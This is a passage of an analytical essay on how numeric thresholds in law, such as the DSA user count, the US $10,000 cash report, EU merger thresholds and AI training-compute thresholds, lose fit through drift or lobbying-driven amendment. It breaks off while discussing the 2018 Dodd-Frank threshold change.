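# How numeric thresholds in technology law hold up under pressure to amend them

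## What a numeric trigger is and what it means for one to last

A numeric trigger is a number in a law that determines who must comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds the value under closer scrutiny. Such triggers are old and ordinary. American businesses with annual gross revenue under $500,000 are exempt from the record-keeping duties in the Fair Labor Standards Act, and firms with at most ten employees need not keep certain logs of workplace injuries. Technology law sets triggers for users, turnover, chip performance and, more recently, the amount of computation that goes into an AI model. A trigger's covered group is the set of firms, products or models that it brings under a law at a given time. This group can change when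 legislators move the number, but also while the number stays the same.

### The parts of a trigger

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contains one of the best-known numeric triggers in technology law. Article 33 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU. They take on extra duties once the European Commission designates them as very large.

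The threshold is based on the number of people who use the service in a month, whom the law calls "recipients". Legislators chose this measure rather than revenue or staff because they were worried about reach. In *Recital 76*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, they reasoned that a service which reaches a significant share of the population may pose risks with a disproportionate impact. They set that share at a tenth of the EU's population, which was 45 million people.

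A numeric threshold also needs a counting rule. Under the Digital Services Act, each provider calculates its own average of monthly users over six months. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), providers had to publish the first result by 17 February 2023 and a new one at least every six months after that. The European Audiovisual Observatory points to Recital 77, which excludes people who see a platform's content only incidentally, through another company's links or search index, and it adds that the Commission may later settle finer points of method. Airbnb's *Information on average monthly active recipients in the European Union* gives about 33.5 million for August 2023 to January 2024, roughly a quarter below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues blame self-assessment for widespread "null compliance"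 with an earlier AI policy in New York, where each firm decided alone whether the policy applied to it. Under the Act, by contrast, the counts are at least public, and the Commission makes the designation.

The 45 million is in an article of the regulation itself. Other numbers are in an annex, an executive order, a regulator's rule or guidance. The location determines who can change the number and how many others must agree. Ordinarily an article changes only when the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, pass a new law. But Article 33 requires the Commission to adjust the number when the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, or from its level at the last adjustment. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which can change non-essential parts of a law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. In the Digital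 Markets Act, a companion law on the market power of large platforms, Recital 22 lets the Commission revise the method of counting but not the thresholds.

A trigger also imposes a duty. A designated service must assess the systemic risks it creates and help pay for its own supervision. The fee rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, scale each service's fee with its user count, so even a platform far above 45 million users has a reason to count conservatively. A firm gains more from a change to the number, the count or the designation when the duty is heavier.

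### Why legislators use numbers

Legislators could have applied the extra duties to any platform large enough to threaten society, and left regulators and courts to decide which platforms those are. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyses that choice in economic terms. A rule's content is set in advance, like a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour. A standard, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content when a judge or official applies it to what someone did. Rules typically take more work to create, because someone has to settle their content before any case arises. Standards take more work to use, because people must guess what they require and adjudicators must then decide. Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to reflect it than to reflect a standard whose content is settled only after they act.

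For example, the EU's data protection law requires an impact assessment from organisations that process personal data "on a large scale", which is a standard. It left the concrete measure to the member states, which set different numeric thresholds, most of them counts of people, as Heim and Koessler note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

Numeric triggers match risk poorly. A platform with 44 million users poses much the same risk as one with 46 million, other things equal, but only the larger one has to assess it. Most risks vary continuously, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, but a threshold divides firms into two groups. It also relies on whatever regulators can measure, even where the risk depends partly on other things. Every numeric trigger therefore covers some firms it should exclude and misses some it should cover.

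How badly a threshold fits depends on the quantity it uses, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing that quantity by starting from the law's purpose. Headcount or revenue suits a law meant to spare small businesses, test results suit one aimed at a dangerous capability, and user numbers suit one aimed at disruption across society. For AI, they advise against ordinary measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build an influential model, and a revenue threshold could also cover a huge retailer or manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI.

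### Training compute and the case for a first filter

For AI, legislators have mostly based numeric triggers on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts a model's parameters, a very large set of internal numbers, to fit the data that the developer supplies. The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in a format that computers use for decimals.

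It is easy to confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip. Heim and Koessler work through an example with Nvidia's A100, a processor for AI work with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one such chip running for a week performs

312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

At that rate the EU's line for AI models with systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP, equals about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or 5,300 running for ten weeks. The 10^26 that recurs in American AI law equals ten times as much. (Real training runs fall short of the rated speed and so need more chips or more time.)

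Compute is appealing as a trigger largely because a developer can estimate it before training, from the planned architecture and the amount of data. Developers have strong reason to make that estimate when a run will occupy tens of thousands of chips. User numbers, by contrast, exist only after release, and nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A compute threshold therefore lets a law impose duties that must begin before training. Protection against theft is one example, since security has to be in place before anyone tries to steal the model.

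Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. A threshold that high exempts universities and most start-ups without a separate test of company size. But by the estimate they cite, the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so developers with less money can reach a fixed threshold over time. A compute threshold also helps deter cheating, because companies that rent out computing power can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design, and a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model.

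The weak point of a compute threshold is that compute tracks risk only loosely. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk, but none of these correlations is tight. The danger also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can cope. Heim and Koessler accept these limits, and call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They argue that compute should serve only as a first filter, to determine which developers must notify the government, test their models and assess the risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards a model needs, and a developer whose model turns out to be harmless should be free to drop the precautions.

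Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar view with less enthusiasm. They conclude that compute thresholds, if legislators use them at all, may work best as an easy initial screen, and never alone. They also list more defects. Models for text, images and other media need very different amounts of compute, and compute doesn't measure how widely a model spreads. Developers have also begun to shift computation from training to answering questions, and they train new models on the outputs of older ones, which makes compute harder to count. Some respondents to a draft defended compute thresholds as necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but everyone who addressed the subject agreed that the flaws were significant.

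The filter argument holds up fairly well against these objections, because a mistake at the filter stage leads to a notification and some testing, while a mistake in a final rule could mean the loss of a product. The filter argument also fits the broader argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) that governments make evidence harder to gather if they demand strong evidence before regulating AI at all. Reporting duties above a rough threshold are one way to start gathering it.

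Neither Heim and Koessler nor Bommasani and colleagues expect the threshold to stay fixed. Heim and Koessler say regulators might lower it because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Regulators might also raise it, either because cheaper chips let small developers they have little wish to supervise cross it, or because experience shows that models just above it are safe. Bommasani and colleagues go further and want laws to let regulators replace the metric itself.

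### Amendment and drift

A trigger can therefore last even when its number changes. Political durability means how well a trigger keeps covering the group that legislators intended, despite drift and pressure to amend it. A trigger can fail through amendment, when legislators raise the number until the firms they originally wanted to cover drop out. Such a failure can be traced to a bill, a vote and a date. A trigger can also fail through drift, when the text stays the same but the world changes so that the law covers the wrong group. A change in which firms are covered is not always a failure. For example, a platform that grows past 45 million users joins the covered group as legislators intended.

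The idea of drift comes from research on the American welfare state. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that social programs protected people against less in the decades after 1970 because the risks people faced had changed and the programs had not kept up. Most scholars had looked only at the rules and concluded that the programs were largely intact, since few had suffered deep formal cuts. Some of the drift was accidental, but opponents of the welfare state had also worked to prevent updates, as when they defeated the health care reform of the early 1990s. That defeat would not count as a change in a study of formal policy changes, although it left millions of people exposed as private coverage shrank.

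Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, explain why the strategy works. American institutions make it far harder to update a law than to block an update, and blocking attracts less notice and is harder to trace to anyone. Legislators therefore try to write in automatic updates, such as indexation to inflation. Drift can enlarge or shrink a policy. In their four cases, labour law and health coverage contracted, while welfare and disability insurance expanded. Galvin and Hacker use "drift" only for rules that stay fixed, and "conversion" for cases where officials reinterpret a rule. It would be conversion, for example, if the Commission changed who counts as an active user but kept the threshold at 45 million.

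The welfare cases may not fully apply to thresholds for companies. Galvin and Hacker find that politicians and organised groups push back against drift much more than voters do. Firms hurt when drift pulls them into a law have trade associations and lawyers, but the public will probably never hear about the firms that drift lets out, even though it bears the loss. Legislatures will therefore probably correct a threshold that covers too many firms sooner than one that covers too few.

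The political scientist Eric Patashnik's work is more relevant to amendment. In *Reforms at Risk*, he followed reforms in fields such as taxation, farm subsidies and airline regulation after they became law, and argued that the ones that lasted had broken up the old arrangement of interests around the policy. On a Niskanen Center podcast in 2021, he said durable laws do this by building a coalition with a stake in them, prompting firms or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and dividing the opponents. Until then a law is vulnerable, and he cited research that found programs were most at risk during their first ten years.

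He also said that policies with scattered beneficiaries and large, concentrated losses are likely to run into trouble. A threshold that singles out big technology firms looks very much like such a policy, because each member of the public gains a little safety while a handful of companies bear the cost. Companies that have already paid for compliance staff might come to defend the law, or at least stop fighting it, but nothing guarantees this. Legislators also can't make a law last through its wording alone. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, point to the American tax reform of 1986, which began to unravel when George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when it passed, became president and pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

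*How long do policy changes matter*, an analysis mainly of American state referendums, found that lack of attention explained the persistence of policies better than the idea that laws build their own support. People stopped thinking about the subject once the vote was over. Smaller samples of legislation and of referendums abroad showed a similar pattern. Referendums are quite different from technical thresholds, but if the finding holds for both, a threshold is most likely to last while nobody has a reason to look at it.

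Each review that keeps a threshold current also gives its opponents an occasion to ask for further changes. This could be a problem for AI, because Heim and Koessler wanted officials to re-examine the American compute threshold at least every couple of months. Article 33 of the Digital Services Act avoids some of this pressure because the Commission adjusts the threshold of 45 million users only in response to population changes, which also determine whether it rises or falls. The drawback is that if Europeans start using more platforms, the threshold stays the same and the law covers more companies.

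## How a number goes stale when nobody changes it

### The $10,000 cash report

American banks must report to the government any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Congress created this duty in the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 but left the number to the Treasury, which chose $10,000 in a 1972 regulation and has never adjusted it for inflation. Casinos, money transmitters and some other businesses file the same reports. All the reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that shares them with police and prosecutors.

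The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the $10,000 threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with prices since 1972. If inflation has run at about 3% a year since 2023, the adjusted threshold would be close to $80,000 by the end of 2026. In 2023, $10,000 bought what about $1,370 bought in 1972, so the Treasury now gets reports on transactions that would have been too small to report in 1972.

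Businesses also file many more reports than they used to. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993) counts 9 million in 1992. Businesses filed 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023, and the House Financial Services Committee (2026) puts the 2025 figure at about 21.5 million. GAO says only that inflation may have contributed to this growth. Congress and the Treasury also made more kinds of business file, and since 1987 banks have had to add together related transactions on the same day, which software now does better than tellers did. Card payments and new exemptions kept the number of reports lower than it would otherwise have been.

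To isolate the effect of inflation, GAO applied an indexed threshold to the actual filings. That threshold would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year from 2014 to 2023. Even a threshold of $20,000 would have removed 65% of the 2023 reports. In 1994, GAO had estimated that raising the threshold to $20,000 would cut reports by half, so a larger share of reports now falls below that amount.

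Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of the 167 million reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's portal. Critics of the threshold often quote this figure, but it is a rough measure and doesn't prove that the extra reports are useless. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any of them, or read a summary on the search screen without leaving a record. Newer reports have also had less time to become relevant to a case, although even for 2014 reports the share had reached only 7.6% nine years later.

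The size of a transaction is a poor guide to which reports investigators want. In 2023 agencies opened about 3.4% of the reports for more than $50,000 and 2.2% of those for less. The type of business made a bigger difference. Leaving aside the FBI's own system, agencies opened 9.8% of recent reports from money services businesses, such as money transmitters, and 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. Indexation would therefore have removed many unread reports, but also most of those that investigators read. FinCEN has started to filter by type of business and location in at least one place. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions at Border Money Services*, reports that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

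### Why the number persists

The agencies that use the reports defend the threshold. GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access, and 60% replied. It estimated from the replies that 76% of agencies thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. About half thought a lower one would help them, and among those that named an ideal amount, two thirds chose one below $10,000. This isn't surprising, because banks, not the agencies, pay for the reports.

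The agencies point to a benefit of the cash reporting requirement that the low access figures don't measure. Criminals who know the threshold split their deposits to stay under it, which gives banks a reason to file a separate report on suspicious activity. The requirement can therefore help catch someone even if no bank ever files a cash report on them. But launderers who move large amounts would also have to split their deposits if the threshold were $20,000. And an estimated 64% of agencies said they could have worked about as efficiently from suspicious activity reports if the cash reports had been unavailable. Still, the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators, who get about 35 cases a year from cash reports, told GAO that a higher threshold would seriously damage their work.

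The cost of filing is spread thinly. FinCEN's figures imply that each report costs about $3.40, while most of the banks and credit unions that GAO asked estimated between $10 and $81. At those rates, 20.9 million reports would cost between $71 million and $1.7 billion a year. GAO found in 2008 that all of the roughly 17,000 US deposit-taking institutions bore some of the cost, but fewer than 30 filed over half the reports. More recently, three large banks have filed nearly 30%. At $3.40 a report, each would spend about $7 million a year, hardly enough to justify a major political fight for a bank of that size. At $81, each would spend about $170 million, so it matters a good deal which estimate is right.

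Banks have also already paid for the software and staff. The Treasury lets them exempt some low-risk business customers, but the larger banks told GAO they rarely do, because proving a customer qualifies takes longer and carries more legal risk than filing the report. Patashnik argued that such investments help protect a law. Here they seem to have weakened the opposition without winning support, since most of the banks and credit unions still wanted a higher threshold.

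A number can also go stale because the people who must agree to change it don't act. The Treasury could raise the reporting threshold by itself, since it is set by regulation. It considered the change with an advisory group in 2004 and asked users of the reports about it in 2019, but left the threshold unchanged both times. Congress then passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which required the Treasury to review the threshold and report by January 2022. The review was still unfinished in mid-2024, which FinCEN blamed on competing priorities. Congress hasn't raised the threshold either. Pasquali's *Plan to Reform Currency Transaction Reporting Clears US Legislative Panel* describes an earlier unanimous vote by a House committee to adjust it for inflation every five years, but that plan never became law.

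Two bills would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000. The House bill would reduce the compliance burden on banks and credit unions by 60 to 80 percent, according to Rep. Loudermilk's office (*Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, 2026). The committee approved it by 30 votes to 24 (wtfvote.us, *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*), so support is no longer unanimous. The Senate bill would also adjust the threshold for inflation every five years (Office of Sen. Kennedy, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025). Even $30,000 is only about 41% of the 1972 threshold's value in 2023 dollars.

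Pressure on the Treasury has also grown. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee complained that FinCEN had proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes without changing the thresholds. A month later members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the $10,000 threshold (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Gacki replied that senior Treasury officials might act.

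Proposals to lower a threshold can stall for just as long. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed that banks keep records of some cross-border transfers starting at $250 instead of $3,000. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that they withdrew the plan in November 2026, after it had been pending for six years. But inflation keeps lowering the real value of the $3,000 threshold, so officials who want more records get some of them without an amendment.

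The cash report has covered more and more transactions for half a century, although Galvin and Hacker's work makes it natural to expect that well-organised businesses would soon get legislatures to correct a threshold that covers too much. The delay seems to have two causes. The cost to any one bank is modest, and an organised group inside government wants the reports. A frontier AI law may lack both protections from amendment, because it places heavier duties on a few developers and no police force relies on their safety reports for its daily work.

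### The EU merger thresholds

Inflation has also reduced the real value of the EU's merger thresholds, though the politics are quite different. Under the Merger Regulation of 1989, companies must notify the European Commission of a merger if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU turnover above €250 million. This doesn't apply if each company makes more than two thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. The member governments kept both numbers when they replaced the regulation in 2004. European prices have more than doubled since 1989, so the thresholds now cover companies less than half as large in real terms.

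A bank that crosses the cash threshold takes on a new duty, but a merger that crosses the EU thresholds gets one review in Brussels instead of what could have been several national ones. Companies often prefer that, so they have little reason to demand a higher number. The Commission had wanted lower thresholds from the start and asked for them again in 1996, but national governments wanted to keep cases for their own authorities. They refused a general cut, and in 1997 they added only a second, narrower test for mergers with substantial sales in at least three member states. Since then, inflation has lowered the thresholds in real terms without another vote, giving the Commission part of the cut it wanted.

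The thresholds can also miss an important merger, because turnover has stopped being a good measure of a company's importance. When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, WhatsApp had hundreds of millions of users but very little turnover, and the deal fell below both tests. The Commission reviewed it only because three member states could have reviewed it under their own laws and Facebook asked for a single EU review instead. Indexation would have made no difference, since it would have raised the 1989 number and WhatsApp's turnover was already too low to meet it.

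### How fast a compute threshold falls behind

Inflation took 51 years to reduce the cash threshold to a seventh of its original value. A compute threshold can lose as much, relative to the largest training runs, in about 16 months. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites growth in the training compute of leading AI systems by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, which works out at about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate the time a fixed threshold takes to fall tenfold relative to the largest run is

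1 / log₁₀(4.5) ≈ 1 / 0.653 ≈ 1.5 years.

After three years, the threshold is about a ninetieth of its original level relative to the largest training run. Slower growth delays this decline only a little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This measure is broader than the size of the largest run, but if the largest runs grew at the same pace, the threshold's relative level would fall tenfold in a little under two years.

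The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP has already fallen more than tenfold relative to the largest training run. President Biden's executive order introduced it in October 2023, when no model had reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was nearly five times higher. Less than 16 months later, in February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the threshold.

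Three trends increase the computation used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains that spending on hardware for the largest run has roughly tripled each year. Each dollar of hardware also buys about 1.3 times as much computation as a year earlier, and the longest runs last about 13% longer. Together, these trends imply about 4.4-fold growth a year, close to the 4.6-fold that Epoch AI measures directly. Spending contributes the most, so a loss of confidence among investors would slow growth far more than a pause in chip design would. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats continued growth as feasible and projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time of writing. If the starting point is a run the size of Grok-3's, a threshold of 10^26 operations would be about 1/4,600 of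 the largest run in 2030.

### How many models will cross the line

At any time, a few models use close to the largest amount of training compute, and most use much less. A threshold near that maximum covers only a handful of models. As the largest runs grow, the same threshold falls in the range where many more models are, so each year more new models exceed it than the year before. The number of covered models therefore doesn't grow at the same rate as the largest run.

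In 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many AI models would exceed fixed thresholds of training compute. They used Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 to build scenarios for how future releases would be distributed across different amounts of compute, then counted the models above each threshold. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. Above 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81, with an interval from 45 to 148. If the threshold is instead relative, such as a tenth of the largest training run so far, the number of new models above it each year stays almost flat.

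Epoch AI makes its own projection in a similar way. It first estimates the size of the largest run in each future year from spending, hardware and duration. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below that run much as they have been since 2010, adjusts for how many developers stay close to the largest run, and draws the expected number of models from this distribution. In the middle scenario, the total number of notable models grows by 18% a year. In the conservative scenario, spending levels off once developers finish the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030.

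| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The low and high figures are scenarios in Epoch AI's rows and the ends of a 90% interval in the other row. Epoch AI's middle scenario reaches 80 models at the start of 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's median does. The two forecasts agree fairly closely, but they use the same dataset, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

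The weakest assumption is probably that the number of models will grow steadily. Stanford HAI found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI had already noticed that the yearly number with a known compute figure had fallen since 2021, and attributed most of the decline to late reporting and secrecy. If some of the decline is real, the conservative scenario looks more realistic than its name suggests. But both forecasts cover only notable models, so they miss some of the models above a threshold. As the threshold falls far behind the leading models, more of the models above it are too obscure to enter the dataset. When Epoch AI made its projection, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable.

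Even existing models are hard to count. Epoch AI's published list of models above 10^25, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries, plus 22 models that are probably below the line but might not be. Only nine of the 33 have high-precision estimates. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is a large error for a model near the threshold. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later refinements as one entry, such as DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it. A regulator with a different counting rule could reach a very different total.

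The 33 models came from only 12 developers. This matters for a regulator's workload because the regulator will deal with companies and can examine each company's safety procedures once for all its models. Neither forecast covers the number of developers, which Epoch AI lists as future work.

### When a larger covered group is a mistake

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, treats the growing number of covered models as a failure. It argues that legislators set the 10^26 threshold to cover a handful of models, and that a law covering a couple of hundred imposes a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The Center is an advocacy group that wants Congress to replace fixed numbers with a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

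The argument relies partly on a comparison with inflation, which doesn't hold for training runs. A $10,000 withdrawal is less remarkable today than in 1972 because the money buys less. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP produces a better model each year, because developers learn to use the computation more efficiently. If a model trained with that much computation could help someone make a biological weapon in 2025, one trained with the same amount in 2028 could probably help more, regardless of how far ahead the leading models are by then.

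Whether the threshold has gone stale depends on what legislators wanted it to cover. If they wanted to cover only the few most advanced models, because nobody yet understands what those can do, then 200 covered models are far too many and the threshold should rise with the largest training run. If they wanted to cover every model above some level of danger, the number of covered models should grow as more such models are built. In that case, better defences or evidence that models of a given size are harmless would be good reasons to raise the threshold, but the training of a bigger model would not be reason enough.

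### Capable models below the line

Efficiency also creates the opposite problem, because a dangerous capability can end up in a model that the threshold doesn't cover. Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support fixed thresholds. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023 with 180 billion.

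The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in parameters, but still large. Researchers estimate training compute at about six operations for each parameter and each token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama, so

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

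The better model used about a fifth as much compute as the other. Neither came near 10^25 operations, so the example is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, but it shows that ranking models by compute can put two of them in the wrong order within a year.

Epoch AI gives a wide range for how fast efficiency improves, from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to 10^25 in just under four years at the slow end, and in less than a year and a half at the fast end. A legislator who wants the threshold to keep covering the same capability would have to lower it at that pace, while developers are asking for a higher one.

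In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The Center for Data Innovation lists related techniques, such as pruning, which removes the parts of a model that contribute least. In principle, a law could count the larger model's compute towards the smaller one's total, or cover distilled models by name. New York's frontier AI law originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in amendments of March 2026.

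The third way to stay under the threshold is to spend computation on answers instead of training. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. An immediate 500-token answer therefore takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first works through the problem in 50,000 tokens, the answer takes about 10^16, a hundred times as many, and on hard problems it will often be much better. The training compute is the same in both cases. Models that work this way need additional training to reason well, which counts toward the threshold, but it can be small compared with the original training run.

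Epoch AI judges, for example, that OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably each used less than 10^25 FLOP, given their size. It declined to estimate any reasoning model's compute from test scores, because the scores no longer bear the usual relation to training. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole.

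There are still reasons to use compute as a measure. The largest developers use the same efficient methods in their own big training runs, so the most capable models still tend to be the ones trained with the most compute, and a threshold near the top still covers them. Reasoning at length also costs money on every question, which limits how many people can use it for harm. Distillation worries regulators more, because a small model is cheap to run and anyone can copy it once its developer has published the weights.

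Still, no single number can correct both kinds of drift. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which would bring it closer to the compute used to train the leading models. On Epoch AI's list of 33 models, only Grok-3 and, with much less certainty, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP. The change would have put GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet below the threshold, along with any later model that matches their capabilities with the same compute or less.

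## How lobbying gets a legislature to raise a number

The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has survived decades of complaints from banks, but a more important threshold in American banking lasted only eight years. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to supervise banks with at least $50 billion in assets more strictly than smaller ones. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion for most of the stricter rules. Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology start-ups, had asked for that number in 2015. The bank failed in March 2023, a few months after reporting $209 billion in assets.

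### An easy number to attack

Dodd-Frank required banks above the threshold to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through a rush of withdrawals. They also had to undergo stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession, and write "living wills", plans for winding the bank down if it failed.

In 2015, Richard Shelby, the Alabama Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted to change the $50 billion threshold. At a hearing that March, he complained that in five years no legislator or regulator had properly explained where the figure came from (Senate Banking Committee, *Examining the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks*, 2016). He could call the number arbitrary, whereas an opponent of the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users has to answer the reasoning in that law's preamble.

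The critics had evidence too. Oliver Ireland, a former Fed lawyer, cited a government study of banks above $50 billion, which found that the danger they posed to the financial system varied by a factor of more than 100. Simon Johnson, an economist at MIT, replied that Dodd-Frank already let the Fed regulate a $50 billion bank less strictly than a giant one, and that the Fed was doing so. Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, added that Congress had never meant to cover only banks that could bring down the whole system, citing the damage that the collapse of National City, a regional bank, had done to Cleveland.

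Johnson's reply doesn't explain why the banks needed Congress if the Fed could adjust the rules. Ireland reads the statute as letting the Fed raise the threshold for some of the duties but not for others, including the capital and liquidity requirements, which were among the most expensive. On that reading, only an amendment could raise the threshold for those requirements.

### The banks in the middle

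The campaign came mainly from banks not far above the threshold or about to reach it. Deron Smithy, the treasurer of Regions Bank, spoke at the hearing for a coalition called the Regional Bank Group. Greg Becker, SVB's chief executive, didn't appear in person but sent a written statement, which accounts of the case often call testimony. According to The Lever, an investigative news site, Becker wrote that SVB would soon reach $50 billion and would then have to divert money from lending to compliance without meaningfully reducing risk, because its business had a "low risk profile." He proposed a threshold of $250 billion instead. Two months later, Silicon Valley Bank's *Sixty-Two Mid-Size and Regional Banks Write in Support of Shelby Systemic Risk* (2015) announced that 62 banks had endorsed Shelby's legislation.

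These banks had the most to gain, because raising the threshold to $250 billion would free a bank with $60 billion in assets from most of the rules but do nothing for one with $2 trillion. Compliance also costs a smaller bank more in proportion to its size. The sociologist Kim Pernell said in an interview that stress tests require huge amounts of paperwork, and that JPMorgan has a whole team for such things (Nguyen, 2023, *When should a bank be considered "too big to fail"?*). Some legislators distrusted the campaign because of what these banks stood to gain. Bob Corker, a Republican from Tennessee, said he was open to a change but not for groups whose message was "get them not us", according to SIFMA's *Senate Banking on the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks* (2015).

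Few people with influence had a reason to defend the $50 billion threshold. Police support the cash report, but strict bank supervision mainly benefits depositors and taxpayers, who rarely think about it until a bank fails. Even the supervisors were divided. Shelby put two newspaper articles into the hearing record, one reporting that the president of the Atlanta Fed wanted a higher threshold and the other that the head of the Cleveland Fed was open to changes.

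Still, Shelby's legislation didn't become law. The banks already had their number and their arguments in 2015, but they didn't have the votes.

### Moderate Democrats and small banks

After the 2016 election, Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, but they needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. *Army of lobbyists worked to water down bank rules that regulated SVB* (Slodysko and Sweet, 2023) describes how Mike Crapo, the new chair of the Senate Banking Committee, got those votes. He set aside the sweeping repeal of Dodd-Frank that many Republicans wanted and drafted a narrower bill with four moderate Democrats: Jon Tester, Joe Donnelly, Heidi Heitkamp and Mark Warner. The first three faced elections in 2018 in states that Donald Trump had won, and the bill let them show they could work with him. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, let his members vote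 as they liked. The bill passed the Senate with 17 Democratic votes.

The bill's supporters presented it as help for small banks. *The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief & Consumer Protection Act*, a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, begins with home ownership and explains how the bill would help small lenders offer mortgages. The majority leader, Mitch McConnell, opened his speech for the bill with community banks and credit unions (Congressional Record, *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act*, 2018).

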